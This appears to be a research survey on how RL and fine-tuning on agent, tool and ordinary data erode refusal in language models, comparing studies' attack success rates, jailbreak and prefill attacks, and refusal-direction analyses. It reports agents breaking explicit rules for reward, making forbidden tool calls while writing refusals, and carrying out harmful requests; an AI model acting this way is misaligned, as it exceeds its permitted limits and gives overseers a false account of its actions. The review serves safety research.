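All the scores come from an automated judge. In a check of 100 replies from the trained Qwen under the probe, the judge's ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.82 or higher on all three measures, but the humans consistently gave lower safety scores. The judge was sometimes too lenient when a reply presented harmful content in neutral language. It also tended to wrongly count a second, more precise search as a refusal.

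That second error could bias the comparison, since RL teaches models to search repeatedly. If the judge credits trained models with refusals they never made, the unchanged refusal scores may hide a small loss. The scores are also noisy. The untrained Qwen has a refusal score of 91.8 in the Wikipedia comparison and 95.8 in the Google one, although it has no query scores in either. If the source of the search results made no difference to that model, a gap of four points could arise by chance.

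The probe controls how the search agent's reply begins, which most users never do. A milder version relied on instructions alone, and Llama failed to follow them more than half the time. The results therefore don't measure how often a deployed agent would send harmful queries. They are more relevant to products that always search before replying, because those put the model in a similar position without an attacker.

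### Plain requests without a probe

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more natural test. It trained Qwen-2.5 models by RL to answer factual questions with a search tool, and compared them with the same models before this training, using the same tool. Any difference beyond chance is therefore due to the training. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training.

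| Model and training | Mixed harmful requests (919) | StrongREJECT (313) | Jailbreaks from WildTeaming (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, PPO | 39.8% → 51.4% | 52.7% → 63.5% | 87.5% → 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PPO | 29.1% → 32.4% | 27.3% → 36.3% | 83.9% → 87.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.1% → 23.0% | 27.3% → 20.0% | 83.9% → 78.8% |

PPO raised the ASR on all three sets, though the jailbreaks already succeeded so often that the ASR had little room to rise. Yang and colleagues found steady refusal scores after PPO, but the answer safety of their 7B Qwen fell by 3 points with Wikipedia and 4 with Google, which is close to the 3.3-point rise in the first column for the same model. Both results could reflect a small increase in harmful answers that a refusal score doesn't capture.

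The trained agents also searched more often, and more of their searches were unsafe. Part of the rise in ASR may therefore come from the agents finding more information, as with the web and coding agents that got further with harmful tasks after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### PPO and GRPO

The two studies disagree more sharply about GRPO. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did, while in *SafeSearch* GRPO made the agents safer than they were before training. The GRPO agent answered factual questions about as accurately as the PPO agent, so its lower ASR wasn't a result of learning less.

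One reason to expect more damage from GRPO is that it can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question and gets the answer wrong every time, but one attempt finds a passage containing the right answer. Under the reward that Yang and colleagues used, that attempt earns 0.3 and the others 0.2. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.04, so the usual form of GRPO scores the successful search +2 and each of the others −0.5. A difference of only 0.1 therefore pushes the model strongly towards the query that worked best. PPO doesn't rescale the rewards within each question, so the same difference would normally have less effect.

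This explanation is plausible, but neither study isolates the algorithm. Yang and colleagues allowed up to four searches per question with GRPO and two with PPO, and they trained GRPO at half the learning rate. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable and gave it a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model (a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for PPO). They also added a term that stops the model from making its own sampled replies less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* identifies this kind of drop in likelihood as the main cause of failed GRPO training in search agents. The stronger penalty alone could explain why refusal survived. A fair comparison would use the same search limit and penalty for both algorithms and repeat each run several times.

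### Rewards for maths, code and computer use

RL on tasks without tools is a partial control. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models before and after RL that rewarded correct maths answers or working code. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL, but rose by about 25 points in models that other teams had trained by SFT.

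Harmful replies increased in the models that initially refused the most, though the average doesn't show this. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 9.9% of 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection before RL on maths and 15.7% afterwards. The 7B version rose from 14.3% to 17.1%. A maths model that had never been instruction-tuned lowered the average, because its rate fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in another. The two SFT models built from the same 32B model reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so RL still increased harmful replies much less than SFT did in this comparison.

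Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when RL should leave safety alone. In their model, ideal training multiplies the probability of each way of responding, r, to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its chance of success, g:

$$p^{*}(r \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If success is unrelated to safety, average safety stays the same. That assumption seems reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for search, where the most effective query often repeats the request. The theory also treats each prompt separately. A harmful request has no right answer to reward, so the theory predicts no change in how the model responds to it. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on harmless questions can carry over to harmful ones.

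Larger losses appeared in agents that set their own training tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, it completed 55.3% of risky tasks unsafely, up from 39.5%. Greater skill could explain some of that rise, but the agent also carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. In two coding models trained on problems they wrote themselves, the refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

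Refusal declined less in a computer-use agent that had already learned to refuse while acting. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-9B on a mixture of ordinary and safety tasks, after which it avoided harm in 66.3% of risky tasks. RL that rewarded only task completion then raised its success on ordinary tasks from 49.7% to 54.2%, while harm avoidance fell to 64.3%. The test counts a failed attempt as avoiding harm, so greater skill could account for the two-point drop. The original Qwen3.5-9B avoided harm only 5% of the time, too rarely for further training to reduce the rate much, and SFT on ordinary tasks alone changed it to 6.7%.

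RL can also weaken a model's adherence to explicit limits in harmless tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on tool tasks in which breaking a rule, such as a cap on the use of an outside service, could earn more reward than following it. In one experiment, such conflicts made up only a quarter of the training tasks, but after 128 updates the model broke the rules for gain in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task. In a separate test on 32 unfamiliar tasks, a model trained with a penalty for every violation finished the work within the rules 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for one trained on task reward alone. Because the reward favoured breaking rules, this experiment is a harsher test than training on factual questions, where the reward does not depend on harm.

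## Comparisons of the same model with and without tools

Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B was unsafe as an agent even before it was fine-tuned on agent work. Researchers can find out how much of the problem comes from the setting by keeping a model's weights fixed and giving it tools, different instructions or other work to do first.

### Requests that models refuse in chat but carry out with tools

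Gupta built a set of 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a more forceful, jailbreak-style message to a model with tools. A program counts a tool call as unsafe if, for example, the call requests protected health data or leaves out a required approval. The program flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

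Each model received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. The table separates the requests that a model refused in chat from the rest. The figures for the rest can be calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on the rest | Unsafe calls on refused requests, forceful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
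| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

If a model refused a request in chat, it was less likely to make an unsafe call on the same request with tools, but for Qwen3-14B the difference was only 10 points. The forceful wording widened the gap for Qwen and Mistral and had little effect on the others.

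The wording may account for some of the gap. The chat prompts don't mention tools, whereas the tool prompts ask for particular ones, and Gupta acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools. Some chat refusals may also be abstentions. When asked to pull a student's academic history and email it, Llama replied that it couldn't fulfil the request, which is true of any model without access to student records.

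Command-R's rate may have been low mainly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

To look for an internal cause, Gupta located each model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. In four of the five models, activations were lower along this direction when tools were present. Lower values also predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gupta then reset the values to their level in the chat version. This prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

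A weakened refusal signal therefore seems to explain part of the gap. Even this partial explanation is doubtful for Qwen and Gemma, which refused more often when Gupta removed the direction.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also make a forbidden tool call but refuse in its final message in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted the runs in which this happened. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Five of the seven harmful requests in each field used a jailbreak. The models had tools in every run, so the results compare what the models said with what they did, but not how they behaved with and without tools.

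All six models at least occasionally refused in writing but made a forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 wrote 266 refusals, and 211 of them (79%) came with a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

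These counts probably exaggerate the problem. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. Those runs produced about half of the roughly 1,000 contradictions across all prompts, as calculated from the published rates. A model is likely to tell the user that it can't help after a blocked call, and the scorer looks for phrases like "I cannot". Without blocking, contradictions occurred in 511 of about 9,000 runs, or 6%.

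The scorer also reads only the final message, so a model that looks up patient records and then declines to share them counts as contradicting itself. The lookup may still be a breach, but the user doesn't get the data.

Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. It made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models did similarly badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But making no call is also the right response to a harmful request, so excluding runs without calls may remove Claude's refusals from the comparison. Measuring how often Claude uses tools on harmless requests would help show whether it was refusing harmful requests or avoiding tools in general.

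*Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests named a page to use, and a matching harmless request served as a control by asking for a summary of the same page. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so refusal carries over to tool calls to some extent.

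The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, and a cautious model might read it before deciding, but Mistral-Nemo gave a harmful answer after 86.8% of its calls. Its two percentages add up to 133%, so in at least a third of its calls Mistral-Nemo must have written a refusal and then given a harmful answer after receiving the page.

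Mistral-7B, by contrast, seldom fetched the page, but when it made no call, it still gave a harmful answer 64.5% of the time, using what it had learned in training. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models on a test that counted only tool calls.

The internal link between written refusals and tool calls also varied between models. Shifting activations along the refusal direction reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo but increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. In a small trial, training models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in some of them.

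### Harmful questions about images

Tools can weaken refusal even when they can't do anything dangerous. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They used nearly 8,000 harmful requests from three test sets. One shows a person picking a pocket and asks how to do it. The models responded to the requests once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, reading text, labelling objects and running code on the image. These tools only work on the image, so any harm is in the written answer.

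Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on every test set. The average rise was 5.7 percentage points, with rises ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. These are net changes, and some responses shifted the other way. On the largest test set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only without tools and 96 only with them.

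Takehi and colleagues checked the effect of wording more carefully than Gupta did. They tested five closed models with a short prompt and a detailed one, each with and without tools. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points under the short prompt and 4.2 under the detailed one, while the amount of detail changed failures by at most 0.5 points. However, even the short prompt told the models to use tools to answer, so part of the measured effect of tools could come from being told to carry out the task.

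The information the tools returned seems to matter little. In one test, the failure rate with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image was almost the same as with a real one (34.2% and 34.0%).

Takehi and colleagues suggest instead that tool outputs make the harmful request less prominent to the model. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose. This is weak evidence, because a model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the original question and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, which supports the explanation better. But this also replaced the model's first answer with a second attempt, which might have been safer even without the repetition.

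### Agents that become safer as they work

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents became safer over a long session. If using tools steadily wore down refusal, they should have become less safe. The researchers simulated 16 workplaces and services, such as a bank, an email account and a hospital records system, and wrote 400 harmful requests for them. Before each harmful request, the agent used the same tools to complete between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, such as checking a balance or paying a bill. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, then decided whether the agent had acted safely on the harmful request.

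The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, by the number of ordinary tasks it had already done.

| Model | No tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
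| Gemma-4-E4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

After 20 ordinary tasks, the models' average scores on two tests of tool-calling skill had changed by less than one point, so they didn't become safer by losing the ability to use tools. Safety also rose on AgentHarm, by 23 points on average, and on Agent-SafetyBench, by 8. A system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests made them safer from the start, but safety still rose by 5 to 73 points over the session in six of the seven models. The seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed at about 79%.

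To see which part of the session mattered, Sun and colleagues kept the user's ordinary requests in the conversation history but replaced the agent's replies with short agreeable sentences, unrelated text or nothing. Safety still rose in every model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.5% safety with the agreeable replies, compared with 57.8% after doing the tasks. But its score on one test of tool-calling skill fell from 79% to 50%, so some of the extra safety probably came from using tools less.

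Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests are the main cause, and suggest that a run of them activates a more careful "agent persona". They didn't test this directly, and some of their results don't fit it well. When they replaced both sides of the conversation with unrelated text, safety still rose to 70.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 77.2% in Qwen3.5-9B, higher than either reached after real tasks. But a long conversation isn't enough by itself, since safety fell by 8 points in Qwen3-4B and by 10 in Qwen3-30B-A3B when they left both sides blank.

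Whatever the cause, these results are evidence against the view that tool use by itself makes models unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B handled only about 1 in 18 harmful requests safely, but more than half when it completed a few routine tasks first, even though its weights, tools and instructions stayed the same.

The study had no chat condition, so its results don't show that tools are harmless. Adding tools could lower a model's safety at the start of a session, and ordinary work could then restore some or all of it. This would fit the other four studies, which all put the harmful request at the beginning. If so, the gaps they found may be larger than those for agents that have already been working for a while.

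The result from Sun and colleagues also doesn't directly conflict with the finding by Takehi and colleagues that failures rise with the number of tool calls. Takehi and colleagues counted calls a model made while answering the harmful request, whereas the earlier calls in Sun and colleagues' sessions belonged to tasks the agent had already finished. Working on a harmful request with tools may weaken refusal even though a history of ordinary work strengthens it.

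### The right baseline for a fine-tuned agent

Suppose a chat model refuses 80% of harmful requests in chat and 50% when it has tools. A company fine-tunes it on agent tasks, and the resulting agent refuses 40%. Comparing the agent with the chat model suggests a loss of 40 points, but only 10 of those appeared after the fine-tuning. The calculation is:

$$R_{\text{chat, before}} - R_{\text{tools, after}} = (R_{\text{chat, before}} - R_{\text{tools, before}}) + (R_{\text{tools, before}} - R_{\text{tools, after}})$$

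R is the refusal rate. The first bracket is the effect of the setting (30 points here), and the second is the change during fine-tuning (10 points). To measure the second, researchers have to test the starting model with the same tools as the fine-tuned agent. Hahm et al. and Zhan et al. both did this, so the losses they report don't include the gap between chat and tool use.

The system prompt and session history also have to match. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Twenty ordinary tasks earlier in the session made Llama-3.1-8B safer by 52 points. Both changes are larger than any rise in attack success rate (ASR) that Hahm and colleagues found after fine-tuning, so a small mismatch in either the prompt or the history could hide the effect of training or create a false one.

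Even in a matched test, a rise in unsafe calls may only mean that fine-tuning made the model use tools more often. More frequent tool use would probably increase unsafe calls by a model like Command-R, even if it had become no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless versions of the harmful requests, like those in AgentHarm, would show whether tool use had increased for both.

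Training models to call tools may have helped create the gap between chat and tool use. All the models in these studies could already call tools, so their developers had presumably trained them to do so. To test for this effect, researchers would need copies of a model from before and after that training, which none of the five studies had.

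## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal, and why

A fine-tuned agent may refuse less simply because almost any further training weakens refusal. In that case, harmless tool data would weaken it no more than harmless data about cooking or arithmetic. Since 2023, researchers have fine-tuned chat models on many kinds of harmless text that contains no tool calls, and the drops in refusal they measured are the natural comparison for those seen in agents.

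### The first measurements

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each training run made one pass through its dataset. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

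| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These are rates of clearly harmful answers, not refusal rates. Each pair of tests used the same system prompt, so a change of prompt can't explain the rises. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were more likely to get harmful answers than other requests.

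The rises of roughly 12 to 26 points in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 overlap with those in Hahm and colleagues' tool-trained agents, where attack success rose by 9 to 43 points in the preprint and 9 to 34 in the published version. But much of the rise in those agents came from greater skill, and lost refusal explained more than half of it in only one of the eight comparisons. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 presumably already knew how to write most of the harmful answers, so lost refusal probably explains most of their rise. On these figures, training on tool data appears to weaken refusal no more than training on everyday instructions does, and perhaps less.

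### Why later results disagree

Newer models often lose less of their tendency to refuse. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and had another model, Llama Guard, judge the answers. Harmful answers usually became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the questions before training. Among the versions that had learned each task best, the rate ranged from 3.6% after training on science to 7.8% after training on yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on maths.

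The choice of adapter also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers, but not consistently. SafeLoRA is a version of LoRA that keeps the weight changes closer to those made by the original safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was almost as accurate as ordinary LoRA and gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.9%. For Qwen3-8B trained on science, SafeLoRA raised the rate from 5.7% to 9.7% and slightly lowered accuracy.

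Some of the apparent damage to refusal comes from the judge's mistakes. After training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is a single letter, Qwen3-4B seemed to answer 48.7% of the harmful questions harmfully. But many of its replies were only a letter or otherwise incoherent, and Llama Guard, the judge, marked many of these as unsafe. A model trained on rigidly formatted tool calls might answer a harmful question with a meaningless call, which a judge could also mark as unsafe. The measured effect also depends on which harmful questions are used. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set and less safe on another.

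Chance also complicates these results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same training five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although random sampling of the answers may explain part of that gap. The gap is as large as the smallest rise in attack success that Hahm and colleagues found, so attributing a rise of that size to the training data requires repeated runs. A higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-7B.

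Fraser and colleagues found large increases in harm with both Alpaca and Dolly. They describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the models had little trained refusal to lose, and some of the increase may come from learning to follow instructions at all. GPT-4o-mini, a closed model they also tested, became safer after fine-tuning, and they suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service. Such safeguards might also explain why GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell by only 3 points when Hahm and colleagues trained it on code.

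### The training objective

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) compared six training objectives, the quantities that training is meant to improve, using the same models, adapters and step size. They included ordinary SFT, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and ORPO, which combines the two. The study tested the models on harmful requests wrapped in five common jailbreaks.

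After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the training objectives had similar attack success rates. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the rates differed, with those for SFT and DPO rising fastest and ORPO's staying lowest. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7%, but it answered only 60.0% of maths questions correctly. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model links the behaviour to the request. It resulted in an attack success rate of 9.3% and a maths accuracy of 73.5%.

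Averaged over all training sizes, the differences between objectives mostly disappear. On maths, SFT had a mean attack success rate of 8.5%, lower than every other objective except ORPO (6.8%). On the other three subjects, all six objectives were within two points of each other. The evidence that the objective matters therefore comes from the largest training runs. The training data also weren't fully matched, because ORPO and DPO used unsafe answers as examples to avoid. The ORPO models may have kept refusing partly because these examples gave them a little safety training.

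Tool-calling fine-tunes usually use enough data to fall well within the range where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that different training objectives gave different results. A set of 60,000 function-calling examples, the size of APIGen's, exceeds 800,000 tokens if each example averages just 14 tokens. Most such fine-tunes also use SFT. Tool data could therefore look more damaging than a small set of maths questions because of the size of the training run, even if its content is no worse.

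### Safety classifiers that stopped working

Some companies protect agents with a guard model, a classifier that screens requests before the agent sees them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, as a company might to adapt a guard to its field. The refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%.

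Its compliance rate was also 0%, because every output was too unclear to count as a refusal or as compliance, so the result doesn't show that it began to approve harmful requests. Its internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts had become almost identical, which suggests that the model was broken rather than more permissive. The test also used only 20 harmful prompts and scored outputs by keyword, which is a poor method for a classifier that normally outputs a label. LlamaGuard "refused" one prompt before training and three afterwards.

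The result for the third guard, WildGuard, is more useful. In a separate test on four sets of harmful prompts, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate what they know about harm in a few internal directions. To support this, they compare Granite Guardian's collapse with a drop of about 55 points in general models, a figure they attribute to Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. But the largest change in that study's main results on harmless data is a 26-point rise in harmful answers, not a drop in refusal.

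### The same model on tool data and other data

Several of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results are easier to compare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on ordinary harmless data changed the model's rate of harmful answers by less than 3 points. Hahm and colleagues found that training on agent data cut its refusal rate by 24 points on web tasks in the preprint (19 in the published version) and by 13 points on code. For this model, at least, agent data appears to weaken refusal more than ordinary data does.

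But the agents faced harmful tasks with tools, which Llama refused much less often even before fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning cuts the odds of refusal to a third on every request. A model that refuses 98% of requests in chat would still refuse 94%, while one that refuses 32%, as the preprint reports for Llama on web tasks before fine-tuning, would drop to about 14%. The same internal change would lower the refusal rate by 4 percentage points in one test and 18 in the other. Tool data might therefore look worse only because the researchers tested refusal where it was already weak.

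Fine-tuning on data without tools can also weaken refusal a lot, as it did for the SFT models in Cho and colleagues' comparison. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the test setting, researchers would have to test the tool-trained model and its control both in chat and with tools.

### The first few words of a reply

One explanation is that refusal depends mostly on how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also supplied the start of replies for the original Llama-2, before any safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% when the opening was a refusal, depending on the wording. The model had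 learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning "I cannot" seldom goes on to give instructions.

Safety training can succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens of a model's answer. When Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training, their predictions differed most at the start of a harmful answer and much less later on. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time. Human-written training examples rarely contain the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so the models had little chance to learn to stop partway.

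Fine-tuning acts most strongly on the first few tokens of a reply. SFT raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a chat model gives a 1% chance to starting a reply with an action, the push on that token is 0.99, while a later token that it already expects with 95% probability gets a push of 0.05. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and found that the changes were concentrated in the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. Harmless data should also change the opening if agents begin their replies differently from chat models, but this experiment did not test that.

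In a study of agents, Hahm and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on risky code began with "I can't". Fine-tuning on web tasks, none of them harmful, taught the model to give high probability to opening words that start an action instead.

If the opening is all that changed, restoring it should bring refusal back. Hahm and colleagues tried this by starting every reply from the fine-tuned agents with "I can't":

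| Measure | Without "I can't" | With "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful web tasks | 0% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, harmful web tasks | 76.2% | 0% |
| Success rate, harmless web tasks | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Refusal rate, risky code | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Attack success rate, risky code | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Success rate, harmless coding tasks | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The prediction seems to hold on web tasks, but telling the model to begin with "I can't" also cut success on harmless tasks by more than half, so part of the effect is that a model given this opening tends to decline. On code the prediction mostly fails. The agent usually wrote "I can't" and then carried on, still completing nearly half of the risky requests. Either the code training changed more than the opening, or refusal on code depended less on the opening from the start.

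The explanation fits several results from other studies. Kovalenko and Redchych's office agent learned from stock phrases in its training data to decline harmless requests, so tool data can evidently make a model more likely to decline or to act, depending on how the examples begin. The pair of models that exchanged internal signals also became less likely to open with a refusal after training on harmless tasks.

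Training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training ordered in stages. This method suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and it made models harder to trick by supplying the start of an unsafe answer. This would help a chat model more than an agent, because a chat model that stops after one bad sentence has usually done little harm, while an agent may already have deleted files with its first tool call.

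### A shift in the refusal direction

A second explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the refusal direction in a model's activations. It could move the activations for harmful requests so that they no longer point along that direction, or it could change the direction itself so that the old one no longer controls refusal.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured both. They describe refusal by a small group of k directions instead of one, and compare the groups before and after training:

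$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

B₀ contains the original directions and Bₜ the new ones, and the double bars with a star measure the total overlap between the two groups. Drift is 0 if the groups span the same space and 1 if they don't overlap at all. During training, Llama-3.1-8B's activations for harmful requests moved away from the original directions, the directions themselves drifted, and the attack success rate rose.

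This measurement used ten harmful training examples, so it does not show that harmless tool data have the same effect. It also does not show that the drift caused the loss, since both could result from the same training. The repair, which discourages changes along the refusal directions, is better evidence that the drift was the cause. Models trained with it on ordinary tasks had lower attack success rates than models trained with LoRA.

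Hahm and colleagues studied agents fine-tuned on harmless data. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful chat requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. When a fine-tuned agent read a harmful web task, the probe's signal was positive on average across the text and high on words such as "hacking tools", but low at the last token before the reply. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at that token raised the Llama agent's refusal rate on web tasks from 0% to 95.9%.

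A direction that produces refusal therefore survived the fine-tuning. The agents seem to have lost the link between reading something harmful and activating that direction when the reply begins. This connects the first two explanations, because the activations at the last token determine the first word. But the same intervention made agents refuse harmless tasks, so it shows only that they can still refuse, and not whether they can still choose correctly when to do so. The signals were also compared between fine-tuned agents with and without a repair, so the comparison does not show how strong the signal was before fine-tuning.

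The shift can't explain every loss of refusal. In the search agents that Yang and colleagues trained, Qwen's queries became more harmful along a direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

### Learning to answer what one would have refused

The third explanation, argued in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is that harmless data weaken refusal most when they train a model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. A cautious chat model sometimes refuses harmless questions. Training it to answer many of them can teach it to refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful. The effect is small if the model can treat the examples as a narrow exception.

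The experiments used two Llama models and one Qwen model, and scored responses for harm from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training on harmless examples that the models had tended to refuse, average scores on one test, AdvBench, were between 2.1 and 2.8. Training on openly harmful data led to scores of 4.6 to 4.7. A smaller experiment kept the answers the same and varied the starting model's tendency to refuse the questions. Harm scores rose steadily across all four levels of that tendency, though the experiment used a single seed.

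Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca had little effect. The three models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench afterwards. Even at 1.13, at most 3% of answers could have received a 5, far below the 16% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2 in 2023. The tests, judges, models and amount of training all differed, and Qi and colleagues also updated every weight in Llama-2. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what ordinary data do to a newer model.

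On this account, ordinary tool data should do little harm. Chat models rarely refuse to check the weather or order shoes, so learning these tasks shouldn't teach them to overcome a refusal.

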